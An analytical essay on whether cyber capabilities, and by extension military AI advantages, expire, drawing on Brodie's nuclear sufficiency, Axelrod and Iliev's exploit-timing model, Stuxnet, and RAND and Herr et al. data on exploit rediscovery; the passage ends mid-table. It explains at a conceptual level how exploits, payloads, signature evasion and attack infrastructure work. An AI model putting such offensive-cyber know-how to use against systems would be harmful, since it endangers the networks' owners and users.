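# Perishable cyber capabilities, persistent engagement, and whether military AI advantages also expire

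## What would make a military advantage absolute, relative or perishable?

A state's cyber capability consists of the people, tools, access and organisation that let it produce effects inside another state's computer systems. Many such capabilities depend on a flaw in the target's software and fail once somebody finds and repairs it. Some strategists conclude that a state cannot stockpile cyber power as a deterrent, the way it stockpiles nuclear missiles, and must contest its rivals' networks every day. The United States military adopted that view in 2018 under the name persistent engagement. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence, which raises the similar question of whether a lead in military AI also expires or could give one side a lasting or even decisive advantage.

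Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from nuclear strategy, where the idea that a state could have enough of a weapon first developed.

### Brodie and the idea of enough

Bernard Brodie, an American scholar of sea power, began studying the atomic bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. In a memorandum of November 1945, discussed in Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, he claimed that the bomb threatened to make all other weapons relatively unimportant and that no scientist or engineer would find an answer to it worth mentioning. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) then worked out what the bomb meant for war and diplomacy, and Brodie's chapters covered the military side.

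Brodie reasoned that a country has a limited number of large cities, and that once an attacker has destroyed them, each further bomb achieves far less. In the draft of February 1946 he counted 92 American cities with 100,000 people or more, which together held about 29 percent of the population. Suppose, he wrote, that 500 bombs would practically eliminate a country's industrial plant. An attacker with 5,000 could then waste nine of every ten and still succeed. In general, an attacker who needs *n* hits, and whose bombs get through a fraction *p* of the time, needs *n*/*p* bombs, regardless of how many the enemy has.

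Defences change *p*, but Brodie thought they could not change it enough. A bomber force using ordinary explosives has to fly repeatedly, so roughly 90 percent of the planes must return from each raid or the force is worn down faster than the enemy. A defence that shot down one plane in five would defeat such a campaign, but it would be nearly worthless if each plane carried an atomic bomb. In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) reckoned that a country could shoot down nine attackers in ten and still lose its cities.

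In the book's best-known comparison, if 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it matters little that one side has 2,000 and the other 6,000. Bombs beyond the useful number are, in the draft's word, "luxury". Brodie still expected governments to build more, because nobody could calculate the critical number in advance, planners would want a margin, and leaders would try to use a larger stockpile for political advantage.

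The value of an army, navy or air force is relative, because it has to fight the other side's forces. Fifty tanks are a strong force against five and a weak one against five hundred. Quality is relative in the same way. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave the example of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, whose guns had such range and power that older battleships became obsolete. A better missile does not make the other side's missiles obsolete, because missiles do not fight each other. Waltz quoted Brodie, who argued that weapons that need not "fight their like" stay useful after superior types appear.

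*Sufficiency* is the point beyond which more of a capability adds little to a state's security. From here on, an *absolute weapon* means a weapon that has such a point regardless of what the rival has. A *relative advantage* is valuable only while its owner stays ahead of what the rival currently has.

Brodie's sum does depend on the enemy's arsenal if the enemy can use it to destroy bombs before they take off. If only a fraction *s* of the force survives a first strike, the required stock rises from *n*/*p* to *n*/(*p* × *s*), and *s* depends heavily on what the enemy has. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made this point in 1958 in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. One outmoded bomb from an obsolete bomber might wreck a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so even a large arsenal could fail to deter. Deterrence depended on the ability to strike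 second. Waltz accepted this condition and thought that states could meet it fairly easily. He conceded that weapons "do have to survive their like", but considered that much simpler than outfighting them. In a passage that appears in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his later work, he concluded that comparisons of force are irrelevant as long as no state can be confident of disarming another.

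Others never accepted the premise. A Hoover Institution essay on Brodie's book objects that he generalised from two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and that a bomb of the 1945 type may do little damage to a hardened target. Herman Kahn, who like Brodie worked at RAND, held that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and numbers still matter to anyone who plans to win. The debate continued after both men died. *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016) examines whether the United States needs more weapons, and more kinds of them, than it would take to threaten an opponent's society. Sufficiency is therefore contested even for nuclear weapons, where the idea originated. It holds if the damage is unbearable, the defence is poor and the force can survive attack. If any of those conditions fails, the nuclear balance begins to look like a contest between battleships, in which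 relative strength matters.

### Deterrence and the weapon that nobody uses

A state can discourage an attack by building defences strong enough to make it fail, or by threatening a punishment that would make the attacker regret it. Waltz used the word deterrence only for the threat of punishment. He imagined the deterring state telling its opponent that it has no defence but will punish an attack.

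The economist Thomas Schelling explained why punishment escapes the logic of relative strength. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, separated brute force from the power to hurt. With brute force a state takes or holds things, and how much it needs "depends on how much an opponent has". Two armies can cancel each other out. Pain does not cancel: a country that can devastate its enemy is no safer from devastation itself. (Schelling allowed that the enemy's ability to hit back affects whether anyone believes the threat, which is a different matter from whether the threatener could carry it out.)

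He also contrasted brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, with the power to hurt, which works best in reserve. A successful threat never has to be carried out, and damage already done no longer influences the victim's choice. For a threat to work, the victim must know what will happen and which action would bring it on, and must believe that it can avoid the harm by refraining, though the harm need not be certain. Brodie wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact", and he thought a good chance of retaliation, or merely the belief in one, would be enough.

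In Brodie's account, this changes the chief purpose of armed forces. Until 1945 it had been to win wars, and from then on it had to be to avert them. The force he sketched for this purpose would live apart from the rest of the country, on many widely scattered reservations, with its bombs and carriers underground as far as possible. It would have its own communications, and its commander would have the authority to act if the capital and the supreme command were gone. Such a force does nothing, perhaps for decades, and its whole value lies in still being able to act after an attack.

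Brodie could assume that the bomb would still work after a long wait, and that the enemy could know all about it without being able to switch it off. Neither assumption is safe for software weapons. According to another Hoover Institution essay, on AI and the character of war, disclosing a nuclear weapon leaves its power intact, while disclosing the nature of a cyber weapon would almost certainly make it useless.

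### How a cyber operation works

A state that wants to be able to cut the power in a rival's capital through the grid's computers needs four things. The first is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in some system that the grid operator runs. This is often a programming mistake, such as a program that reserves memory for a short message but doesn't check the message's length, so that a longer one spills into the memory that controls what the machine does next. The second is an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw, in this case a message with the attacker's commands in the part that spills over. The third is *access*, a route to the right machine and a foothold there, perhaps through a supplier's network or an infected memory stick. The fourth is a *payload*, the code that produces the intended effect, in this case opening the circuit breakers.

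These parts differ in how specialised they are. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that tampered with Iran's uranium centrifuges, carried a payload designed for that one kind of physical damage. EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that outsiders probably stole from the US National Security Agency (NSA), could deliver almost any payload. Some operations need no exploit because a stolen password gives the same access.

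A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit for one. The name refers to the number of days the software's maker has had to prepare a repair. When the maker learns of the flaw, it writes a *patch*, new code that replaces the faulty part. The attacker's exploit is unchanged, but the overlong message no longer works on a patched machine because the flaw it relied on is gone.

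In a 2017 Vice article, the journalist Joseph Cox used the EternalBlue case to argue that exploits are unlike missiles. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft before a group called the Shadow Brokers put the agency's exploits online, and Microsoft issued a patch. Cox suggested that the equivalent would be the Pentagon phoning a manufacturer about stolen missiles and the manufacturer disabling them remotely. Yet at the end of June that year, after the patch was issued, the destructive program NotPetya spread around the world with the help of the same exploits. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it does not necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside.

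Practitioners say that an exploit is *burned* when its use or exposure has led defenders to find and close the flaw. Every copy of a burned exploit stops working against any target that installs the patch, whereas a state that fires a missile can replace it with another from the same production line that works just as well. Because code can be copied freely, a thousand copies of an exploit are worth no more than one, so the way to count a cyber arsenal is to count separate flaws and separate footholds.

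### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call cyber capabilities perishable may mean any of three things, and the truth of one does not establish the others.

People who call a cyber capability perishable may mean that it decays with time, even if its owner never uses it. For example, a researcher may report the flaw it exploits, the maker may rewrite the program for unrelated reasons, or the target may buy new computers. The political scientist Max Smeets calls this transitoriness. A capability's *shelf life* is how long it keeps working if it is not used.

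"Perishable" can also mean that using a capability destroys it. A cyber operation leaves traces that can lead investigators to the flaw it exploited, which the maker then patches. This doesn't happen every time, so the useful measure is *survival on use*, the chance that a capability still works after one use. A secret tunnel under a border fence has a long shelf life but a low survival on use, because the first raid through it shows the guards where to dig. An aerial photograph of ships in harbour is the opposite, since any number of people can consult it without reducing its value, but it is worthless within a week.

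The remaining claim, that no amount is ever enough, is not necessarily connected to decay. Tanks last for decades and can be used in battle repeatedly, yet no fixed number of them makes a country safe. Nuclear warheads do decay. Many contain tritium, a radioactive gas with a half-life of about twelve years, which their owners have to keep replenishing, but nobody takes this as proof that nuclear deterrence is impossible.

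A perishable stock could still be sufficient. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state finds 20 usable exploits a year, each with an average shelf life of six months. It will have about 20 × ½ = 10 available at any time. If it also uses up eight a year in operations, the stock falls to about (20 − 8) × ½ = 6. If six are enough to do damage that the rival could not bear, the state has a sufficient force, even though hardly any of those six will work two years from now. The exploits' shelf life and how often they survive use determine how quickly the state must find new ones to maintain a given stock. Whether any stock is large enough depends on how much harm it could do, how well the target could defend itself or recover, and whether the target believes the threat.

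The word "expire" is also ambiguous. After 1906 the older battleships fired as well as before, but they had lost their advantage. A patched exploit, by contrast, no longer works on its target, even if the rival is far behind in building exploits of its own. The distinction matters for AI because a trained model keeps running after a competitor releases a better one.

A perishable advantage can still be decisive if its owner can do something irreversible with it before it expires. Brodie expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to be short, but he also thought an aggressor would have least to fear if it alone had the bomb. Waltz noted that a stronger state may be tempted to strike before a rival catches up.

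So there are three questions to answer about both cyber capabilities and military AI. Do they lose their value while unused, does using them destroy them, and is there a quantity of them that would be enough?

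## Why do cyber capabilities expire, and does using them destroy them?

An exploit can expire with time or because its owner has used it, and writers often conflate the two. *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (Hall, 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, called a weapon perishable if its first use made it ineffective. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) used the same word for weapons that gradually stop working even if nobody uses them.

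### The life cycle of a cyberweapon

Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, described a cyberweapon's life by extending a scheme of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who in 2000 had written of a "window of exposure" for software flaws. Smeets's version has six dates:

1. A programmer introduces the flaw.
2. Somebody discovers it.
3. An attacker exploits it.
4. The software's maker learns of it.
5. The public learns of it.
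6. The maker releases a patch.

A weapon can work between the first date and the last. The events can happen in a different order, and a patch can precede the first attack because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Hall and Rowe give the example of a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on 11 November 2014. Somebody published an exploit for it the next day, and there was evidence of attacks by 14 November.

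An attacking state can use only the part of this window after it has found the flaw and built an exploit. For each target, that part ends when the target installs the patch, which may be long after the maker releases it.

In *#ScholarSunday with Max Smeets*, an interview that Stanford's CISAC republished from the journal *Global Policy*, Smeets argued that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as in degree. Planners generally treat the ageing of conventional weapons as gradual, so they can budget for a replacement in a known number of years. An exploit's usefulness, however, drops rapidly once somebody discovers it. Smeets compared an exploit to a piece of salmon that goes off tomorrow, which its owner is likely to eat today. But nobody has a good idea of when an exploit will expire.

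### Expiry without use

Hall and Rowe list several ways an exploit can fail before its owner uses it. An insider may reveal the flaw, a tester checking the target's defences may find it, or a routine update may remove it by accident. Separate researchers also find the same flaws, as when two companies discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other. A government can make exploits expire sooner by reporting flaws to software makers, which disarms everyone whose tools depend on those flaws. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) treats the governance of vulnerabilities as one of the most concrete places to pursue cyber disarmament.

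A capability can also fail while the flaw it exploits remains. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) includes this among the ways to waste months of work, giving the example of an exploit that fails against protections specific to one target. An intruder can also lose a foothold inside a network, even without doing anything. According to *The 4th in the 5th*, an article from the security company Recorded Future, more time helps the attacker before a break-in, because a single weak machine is enough to get in, but helps the defender afterwards, because a single trace may be enough to uncover the whole intrusion.

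The owner of a cyber capability may not know that it has expired. A realistic test could give the enemy a clue, so a state that keeps a tool secret is less sure it will work. Hall points out that a wealthy state can reduce this doubt by building an accurate replica of the target and practising on it.

### Why some tools last longer than others

Smeets developed six propositions to explain why some cyberweapons outlast others. They cover the type of vulnerability, the means of access, the payload, and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender. The same code could therefore last longer for one state than for another.

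Some vulnerabilities are hard to repair. Hall and Rowe describe Hot Potato, an exploit that combined several Windows weaknesses, some of which researchers had reported as early as 2000. Microsoft said it could not fix them without breaking compatibility between versions of Windows. Designers often deliberately put weaknesses into the control systems of power plants and factories, according to an essay from CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, and patching programming mistakes does not remove those weaknesses.

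How an attacker loses access depends on the form that access takes. Hardware tampered with before delivery is very hard to detect, but the tampering is difficult to arrange and to replace once discovered. Malware on a disk is easier to plant but easier to find, because security software constantly scans disks. Malware that exists only in a computer's main memory disappears when the computer is switched off. A stolen password is unaffected by patches, but its owner can change it at any time.

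The payload largely determines how soon the target notices. In Hall's account of Smeets's argument, when a payload takes down an entire system, the maker learns of the flaw sooner after the attack, while a spying tool may keep working for much longer. Smeets suggested that this could help explain why states have used cyberweapons less than espionage tools.

The attacker also chooses how many targets to hit. A wide campaign is more likely to be detected quickly, so the exploit stops working sooner against targets that install patches. But it also reaches more machines whose owners never install them, and the exploit keeps working there. An attacker who publicly acknowledges an operation also gives the target a reason to start searching.

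### The steps between an attack and a repair

After an attack, defenders must succeed at several steps before the same tool stops working against them. Hall and Rowe examined how each step can fail.

Using a cyber capability can destroy it only if the target notices the attack. A program that wipes thousands of disks is obvious, but a quiet intrusion may look like normal activity or an ordinary malfunction. Antivirus programs mostly compare files with known malware, which doesn't help against new malware. Other systems look for unusual behaviour and can catch some zero-day attacks, but they also raise many false alarms.

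Investigators then have to find the flaw, usually by reverse engineering. This means studying the attacker's code to work out what it does and which weakness it exploits. An attacker can make this harder by having the program erase its traces.

The investigators can also extract a signature, a distinctive sequence of bytes by which antivirus software recognises the malware on other machines. A signature can protect those machines before a patch exists. Attackers respond by encrypting the program with a different key for each target, or by reordering its instructions so that every copy looks different. But an encrypted program must decrypt itself in memory before it can run, and the decrypting routine can also supply a signature. Signatures do not protect people who do not update their antivirus software. Microsoft estimated in 2013 that about 24 percent of personal computers lacked up-to-date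 protection.

Next, the maker has to write a patch and test it, because a hasty repair can break other functions or introduce new flaws. This may take days or weeks, and occasionally far longer. A researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's software in July 2016 and reported it privately that October. Attacks began in January 2017, but Microsoft did not release a patch until April. Microsoft said it had wanted to look for similar methods of attack so that the patch would cover more than the reported problem.

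Defenders fail most visibly at the final step, installing the patch. When OpenSSL's developers released the patch for Heartbleed in April 2014, some 600,000 websites were at risk, and about half were still unpatched two months later. A search in January 2017 still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices. Conficker, a worm that exploits a Windows flaw Microsoft disclosed in October 2008, infected nearly eleven million machines and was still spreading years later. Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, two months before the WannaCry ransomware used it, yet a scan that July still found about 50,000 vulnerable systems. Some owners switch off automatic updates because they find them disruptive, and some organisations delay patches until their own staff have tested them.

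An exploit's chance of surviving use depends partly on how likely the target is to notice the attack. Suppose that once a target notices, there is an 80 percent chance that within a year investigators find the flaw, the maker patches it and the target installs the patch. If the owner uses the exploit to black out a city, the target is certain to notice, so the exploit's chance of surviving the year is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the owner uses the same exploit to deliver a spying program that the target has only a one-in-four chance of noticing, the chance of survival is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. Both figures leave out the chance that the exploit would have expired anyway.

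Hall and Rowe do not think this helps armed forces much. Criminals can rely on negligence because they do not care which victims they reach. A military operation has to work against a particular target, which probably patches more diligently, so the attacker has to rely on concealment instead. But a well-concealed attack may have little effect on the enemy. They conclude that reusable cyberweapons are possible but will always be difficult to achieve.

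Expiry hardly matters for some operations. *Cyber C2* (2024) notes that a brief advantage may be enough when the aim is a tactical effect at a particular time and place. A possible example is Israel's September 2007 air raid on a nuclear reactor in Syria, which *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) discusses. Israel allegedly fed Syria's air defences a false picture of the sky while its aircraft flew in. If so, the tool had to work for only one night, because repairing the radar network afterwards would not have restored the reactor.

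### Replacing the burned parts

Baiardi and Sammartino argue in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems* that people who call cyberweapons single-use or fragile focus too much on the payload, which is only one part of the weapon. They describe a larger system with separate modules for spreading, staying on a machine, communicating with the attacker and causing the damage. An attack infrastructure, which is a network of hijacked computers, supports these modules by relaying the attacker's instructions and new code.

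This arrangement lets the attacker replace parts after deployment. If the maker patches the flaw that the spreading module uses, the attacker can send a version that exploits another. The attacker can also send the payload last, after learning what kind of machine the program has reached. Baiardi and Sammartino add that a patch takes days or weeks to produce and install, while an attacker can generate new versions quickly. Even a weapon that works only once may hit a huge number of targets. Dormant access can also last. In one case they cite, a backdoor in add-ons for the online-shop software Magento lay unused for six years before attackers exploited it.

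Their argument rests partly on the assumption that the methods of criminal gangs also apply to state weapons, which they defend by pointing to the close ties between gangs and states. They acknowledge that every exchange with the infrastructure makes detection more likely. The method also works poorly against a machine with no internet connection, where updates may have to arrive on a memory stick. A patched exploit still stops working, and each replacement needs a new flaw, but the attacker can continue without the old exploit provided that the defenders have not also found the infrastructure.

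### When is it worth using a tool?

The owner of an exploit must choose between using it now and saving it for a more important occasion. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. Robert Axelrod had worked on a similar problem, the timing of surprise, in the 1970s. A spy service with a double agent may want to save the agent's big deception for a decisive moment, but if the service waits too long, the enemy may discover the agent.

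In the model, the owner has one tool. The stakes, *s*, are how much the owner would gain by using it in a given period, say a year, and they vary from year to year. (Hall and Rowe describe stakes as the risk of losing the weapon, but Axelrod and Iliev don't use the term that way.) The owner knows this year's stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but not what the stakes will be in any future year. The best policy is to choose a threshold, *T*, and use the tool whenever the stakes reach it.

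Survival on use, *S*, is the chance that a tool used this year will still work next year. *P* measures shelf life as the chance that a tool left unused this year will still work next year. If *P* stays at 0.9, an unused tool lasts about ten years on average, and if it stays at 0.5, about two. *S* and *P* depend on the target as well as the tool, since a vigilant target notices more and patches sooner. The discount factor, *w*, reflects that a gain next year is worth a little less than the same gain today.

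Let *G*(*T*) be the average stakes in the years when the owner uses the tool. The tool's value, *V*, is then:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*

The first half of the equation covers years when the owner uses the tool, gains something immediately and keeps the tool with probability *S*. The second half covers years when the owner waits, gains nothing and keeps the tool with probability *P*. *V* appears on both sides because a tool that survives is worth as much next year as it is today.

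Suppose that a fair die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and that *w* is 0.95. Take a tool with a long shelf life (*P* = 0.9) and poor survival on use (*S* = 0.2), and a policy of using it on a 4, 5 or 6. That happens half the time, and the average gain is 5. So *V* = 0.5 × (5 + 0.19*V*) + 0.5 × 0.855*V*, which gives *V* = 2.5/0.4775, or about 5.2. The same calculation for every threshold, and for two other tools, produces these values:

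| Lowest roll on which the owner uses the tool | *S* = 0.2, *P* = 0.9 | *S* = 0.2, *P* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.8, *P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 14.58 |
| 2 | 4.77 | **4.37** | **14.87** |
| 3 | 5.10 | 4.20 | 14.40 |
| 4 | **5.24** | 3.75 | 12.99 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.96 | 10.38 |
| 6 | 3.91 | 1.75 | 6.22 |

The best threshold is 4 for the first tool, which has a long shelf life but is unlikely to survive use. It falls to 2 for the second, which has a short shelf life, because waiting longer makes the owner too likely to lose the tool before using it. With *P* = 0.5, an owner who waited for a 4 would have a one-in-three chance of losing it unused. The threshold is also 2 for the tool that usually survives use, because its owner risks little by using it and can expect to use it many times. That repeated use makes it worth about 2.8 times as much as the first tool and 3.4 times as much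 as the second.

Using the tool gains the owner *s* but lowers the tool's chance of surviving from *P* to *S*, an expected loss of *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. The owner should use it when *s* exceeds that loss. For the three tools the loss is about 3.5, 1.2 and 1.4, so the lowest rolls worth acting on are 4, 2 and 2. If *S* equals *P*, using the tool causes no such loss and the owner should never wait. Small errors in the threshold do little harm in this example. For the first tool, thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 give values within about 5 percent of one another.

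The best time to use a tool also depends on how the stakes are distributed. A thief with stolen credit card details gains about the same on any day and has no reason to wait. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the first tool does best to wait for one of the top two faces, and so acts in a third of years instead of half. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn that a country that judges its own weaknesses by the attacks it sees in quiet times may be badly wrong, because its rivals may be keeping their best tools for a crisis.

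They also considered the trade in zero-day exploits. As more people search for flaws, each flaw is more likely to be rediscovered and sold to a potential target, which shortens the exploit's shelf life. Owners should then use their exploits when less is at stake, and prices should fall. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) observes that attackers save valuable zero-days for high-value targets, which fits the model, and that AI is speeding up the discovery of such exploits. If defenders make enough of these discoveries, owners have the same reason to use their exploits earlier.

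### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four episodes. The best known is Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the journalist David Sanger, whose account Smeets cites, it originated in 2006, when President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to letting Iran get the bomb or going to war. The operation was meant to set back Iran's nuclear programme and persuade Israel there was a better option than an air strike.

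Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits to get onto computers from memory sticks, spread among machines that shared a printer, and gain full control of a machine. Axelrod and Iliev infer that Stuxnet's shelf life was probably short, since the operation depended on several flaws staying open at once. If each of four flaws independently has a 90 percent chance of staying open for a year, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

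Stuxnet's designers took great care to conceal it. The program made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts that damaged them, while the control panel showed nothing wrong, and it erased itself when it had finished. It escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that this caused a delay of around six months, although Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two.

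The capability was likely to expire soon and to survive being used, and the stakes were high. All three favoured using it at once, as the attackers apparently did. The stakes were also unlikely to rise later, because delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could build a weapon. But the code accidentally spread beyond Natanz and became public. Axelrod and Iliev think the planners may have given too little weight to the consequences. The operation broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, and it alerted operators of similar control systems everywhere, including in the United States.

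In 2012 Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with a program that spread to 30,000 workstations. The company quickly detected and stopped it, and finished cleaning up within four days. Its most important systems were on separate networks and were not harmed. A state should normally save a tool so unlikely to survive use until the stakes are high, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest that Iran saw the stakes as high because it needed to show that it would not be passive after Stuxnet. Errors in the code suggested haste. Smeets also mentions the errors, but thinks the attack may still have served Iran by showing that it would not back down.

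Chinese military espionage against American companies and defence contractors raises the opposite puzzle, because it continued year after year when nothing exceptional was at stake, even though vigilant targets often discovered it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its tools to expire soon anyway, or may have expected them to survive because many targets took years to notice.

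The remaining case involves trade rather than computers. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics and car makers need. China controlled 97 percent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then began investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev considered this a blunder, because China had used up leverage in a fairly minor dispute that would otherwise have lasted for years. They may have underestimated how well that leverage would survive. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, in a trade dispute with the United States, the restrictions still hurt.

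These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes and the two probabilities after the event, partly from what the attackers did. They inferred high stakes from Iran's early use of a poorly concealed tool, and they could explain China's constant spying by either a short shelf life or a good chance that the tools would survive use. A proper test would need estimates made before anyone knew the timing of the attack.

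### What the model leaves out

In the model, the target does not react to the owner's strategy. A real target knows that rivals may be saving their best tools for a crisis, so it can search its networks and patch them faster as tension rises. *S* and *P* would then fall just when the stakes were highest, which weakens the case for waiting. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledged this limitation and suggested a game-theoretic version in which both sides hold tools, learn from each other and try to deter each other. They also treated the stakes in each period as independent of those in the last, although crises usually build over weeks or months.

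The model also assumes that the owner knows whether the tool still works. If there is a 70 percent chance it works, the expected gain from using it in a crisis falls to 70 percent of the stakes, and a commander whose plans depend on it may have to prepare an alternative.

The model contains a single tool, which is its most important simplification for a state with a large cyber force. A state with a good substitute loses less than *V* when one tool fails, so it can justify using that tool at lower stakes. But tools from the same state are often related. Baiardi and Sammartino note that different weapons from one attacker usually share at least part of their infrastructure, so investigators who trace one operation may uncover others. The owner then has to consider the possible loss of related tools before using any of them, and an arsenal of twenty exploits that all depend on the same few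 servers may be much easier to lose than twenty independent ones.

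## How long do cyber capabilities last in practice?

Axelrod and Iliev had to guess how long exploits stay usable for their timing model, because people who own exploits rarely let outsiders count them. In 2017, two research teams published measurements. One found that outsiders discover a little under 6 percent of a stock of secret flaws each year. The other estimated rediscovery at between 11 and 22 percent for most of the software it studied. The case for stockpiling exploits depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate.

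### A private stockpile

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private exploit-development group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They call the group BUSBY and thought its collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead when an outsider found a flaw it relied on and made it public. Many exploits were still alive when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Averaging only the dead ones would give too low a figure, because exploits that die quickly are over-represented among them. Ablon and Bogart instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, common in medical research, which includes each living exploit for as long as it has been observed. Roughly, if 100 exploits are under observation at age two and five die before age three, the chance of surviving that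 year is 95 percent. Multiplying the chances for successive periods gives the chance of reaching any age.

Ablon and Bogart applied the method to the 127 exploits that were clearly alive or dead and had a known date of discovery. A quarter of them died within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years. The mean life was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Many of the exploits hadn't died yet, so to calculate the mean, Ablon and Bogart had to assume that an exploit's risk of death is the same at every age. A few very long lives also pull the mean up, so the five-year median is a better guide for a planner who wants to know whether a particular exploit will probably still work.

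The sample leaves out two groups of exploits that would move the average life in opposite directions. In 21 cases, programmers had removed the flaw while rewriting the software, apparently without noticing it. These exploits still worked on old versions but not on the latest one, so the true average is shorter for a target that updates promptly. Another 13 exploits attacked products that their makers no longer maintained. Ablon and Bogart called these flaws "immortal" because no patch will ever come.

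The study measures how long exploits stay secret and provides little evidence about whether they survive being used. None of the developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer had exposed one of their exploits by using it, but developers seldom learn what customers do with them. The developers also said that most of their exploits stopped working because the code changed. BUSBY's own records suggest otherwise, with 75 exploits lost to disclosure by outsiders and 21 to code rewrites.

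Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in the lifespan of exploits by type of vulnerability, operating system or whether the source code was public. Smeets had expected the type of vulnerability to affect how long a weapon lasts. Exploits for Linux had an estimated life of 8.6 years and those for Windows 6.4, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. So few exploits expired in each category that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

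Ablon and Bogart then asked what share of a stockpile's exploits died between inspections if the owner removed the dead ones each time. The median loss was 5.76 percent with yearly inspections, which they usually give as 5.7, and 0.87 percent with inspections every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years it was about 40 percent. They warned that people who argue about whether such losses are high or low often don't specify the period.

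### Why another study found more rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from software makers' records. At least two independent parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for the Firefox browser and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but that was two flaws out of 57, and OpenSSL's records were so incomplete that they listed only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

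An earlier version of the paper had given higher rates, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20 percent within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then acknowledged that some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were automatic duplicates from Google's testing system or repeat reports from one person. The revised paper removed them, which cut the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

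Much of the remaining gap arises because the teams examined different kinds of flaws. BUSBY selected flaws it could turn into working exploits, while makers' records cover any serious flaw that somebody reported, including those that are easy to find. Figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, support this explanation. Researchers rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws on its platform and 28.1 percent of those in the next tier down.

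The two studies also counted different events. RAND counted cases in which the public found a flaw that a private group already knew about. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which any two parties reported the same flaw, and those parties may well use the same tools and compete for the same rewards. Neither method detects a second spy agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

The measured rate of discovery also depends on the age of the flaws. Herr and colleagues counted from when somebody first reported a flaw to the maker, and more than 60 percent of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of that report. A stockpile, by contrast, contains many old flaws that people have failed to find for years. Suppose that a state acquires 100 flaws, of which 30 are easy to find and have a 50 percent chance of discovery each year, while the other 70 are hard to find and have a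 5 percent chance. It loses 18.5 percent of them in the first year. By the fifth year nearly all the easy ones have gone, and it loses only 6.4 percent of what is left. Accurate studies of new flaws and of old stock would therefore report very different rates.

Herr and colleagues accepted that the two studies asked different questions but still thought RAND's figures too low, especially the loss of under 1 percent in 90 days. Their own figures at three months were 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. They also objected that RAND's data were few and secret, so nobody could check them. But their own method misses some rediscoveries, because software makers stop recording them once a patch is out.

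BUSBY's exploits are probably the better guide to a state's arsenal, though they come from a single group. The only direct evidence about a government's stock is a tiny sample. Others had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked. Herr and colleagues noted that this would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent but advised scepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the leak contained.

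### From yearly losses to half-lives

If outsiders find a fraction *r* of a stock each year and nothing else depletes it, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Half the stock is gone after ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years, which is its half-life.

| Yearly loss | Where the figure comes from | Half-life | Share left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Median yearly loss in Ablon and Bogart | 11.8 years | 75% |
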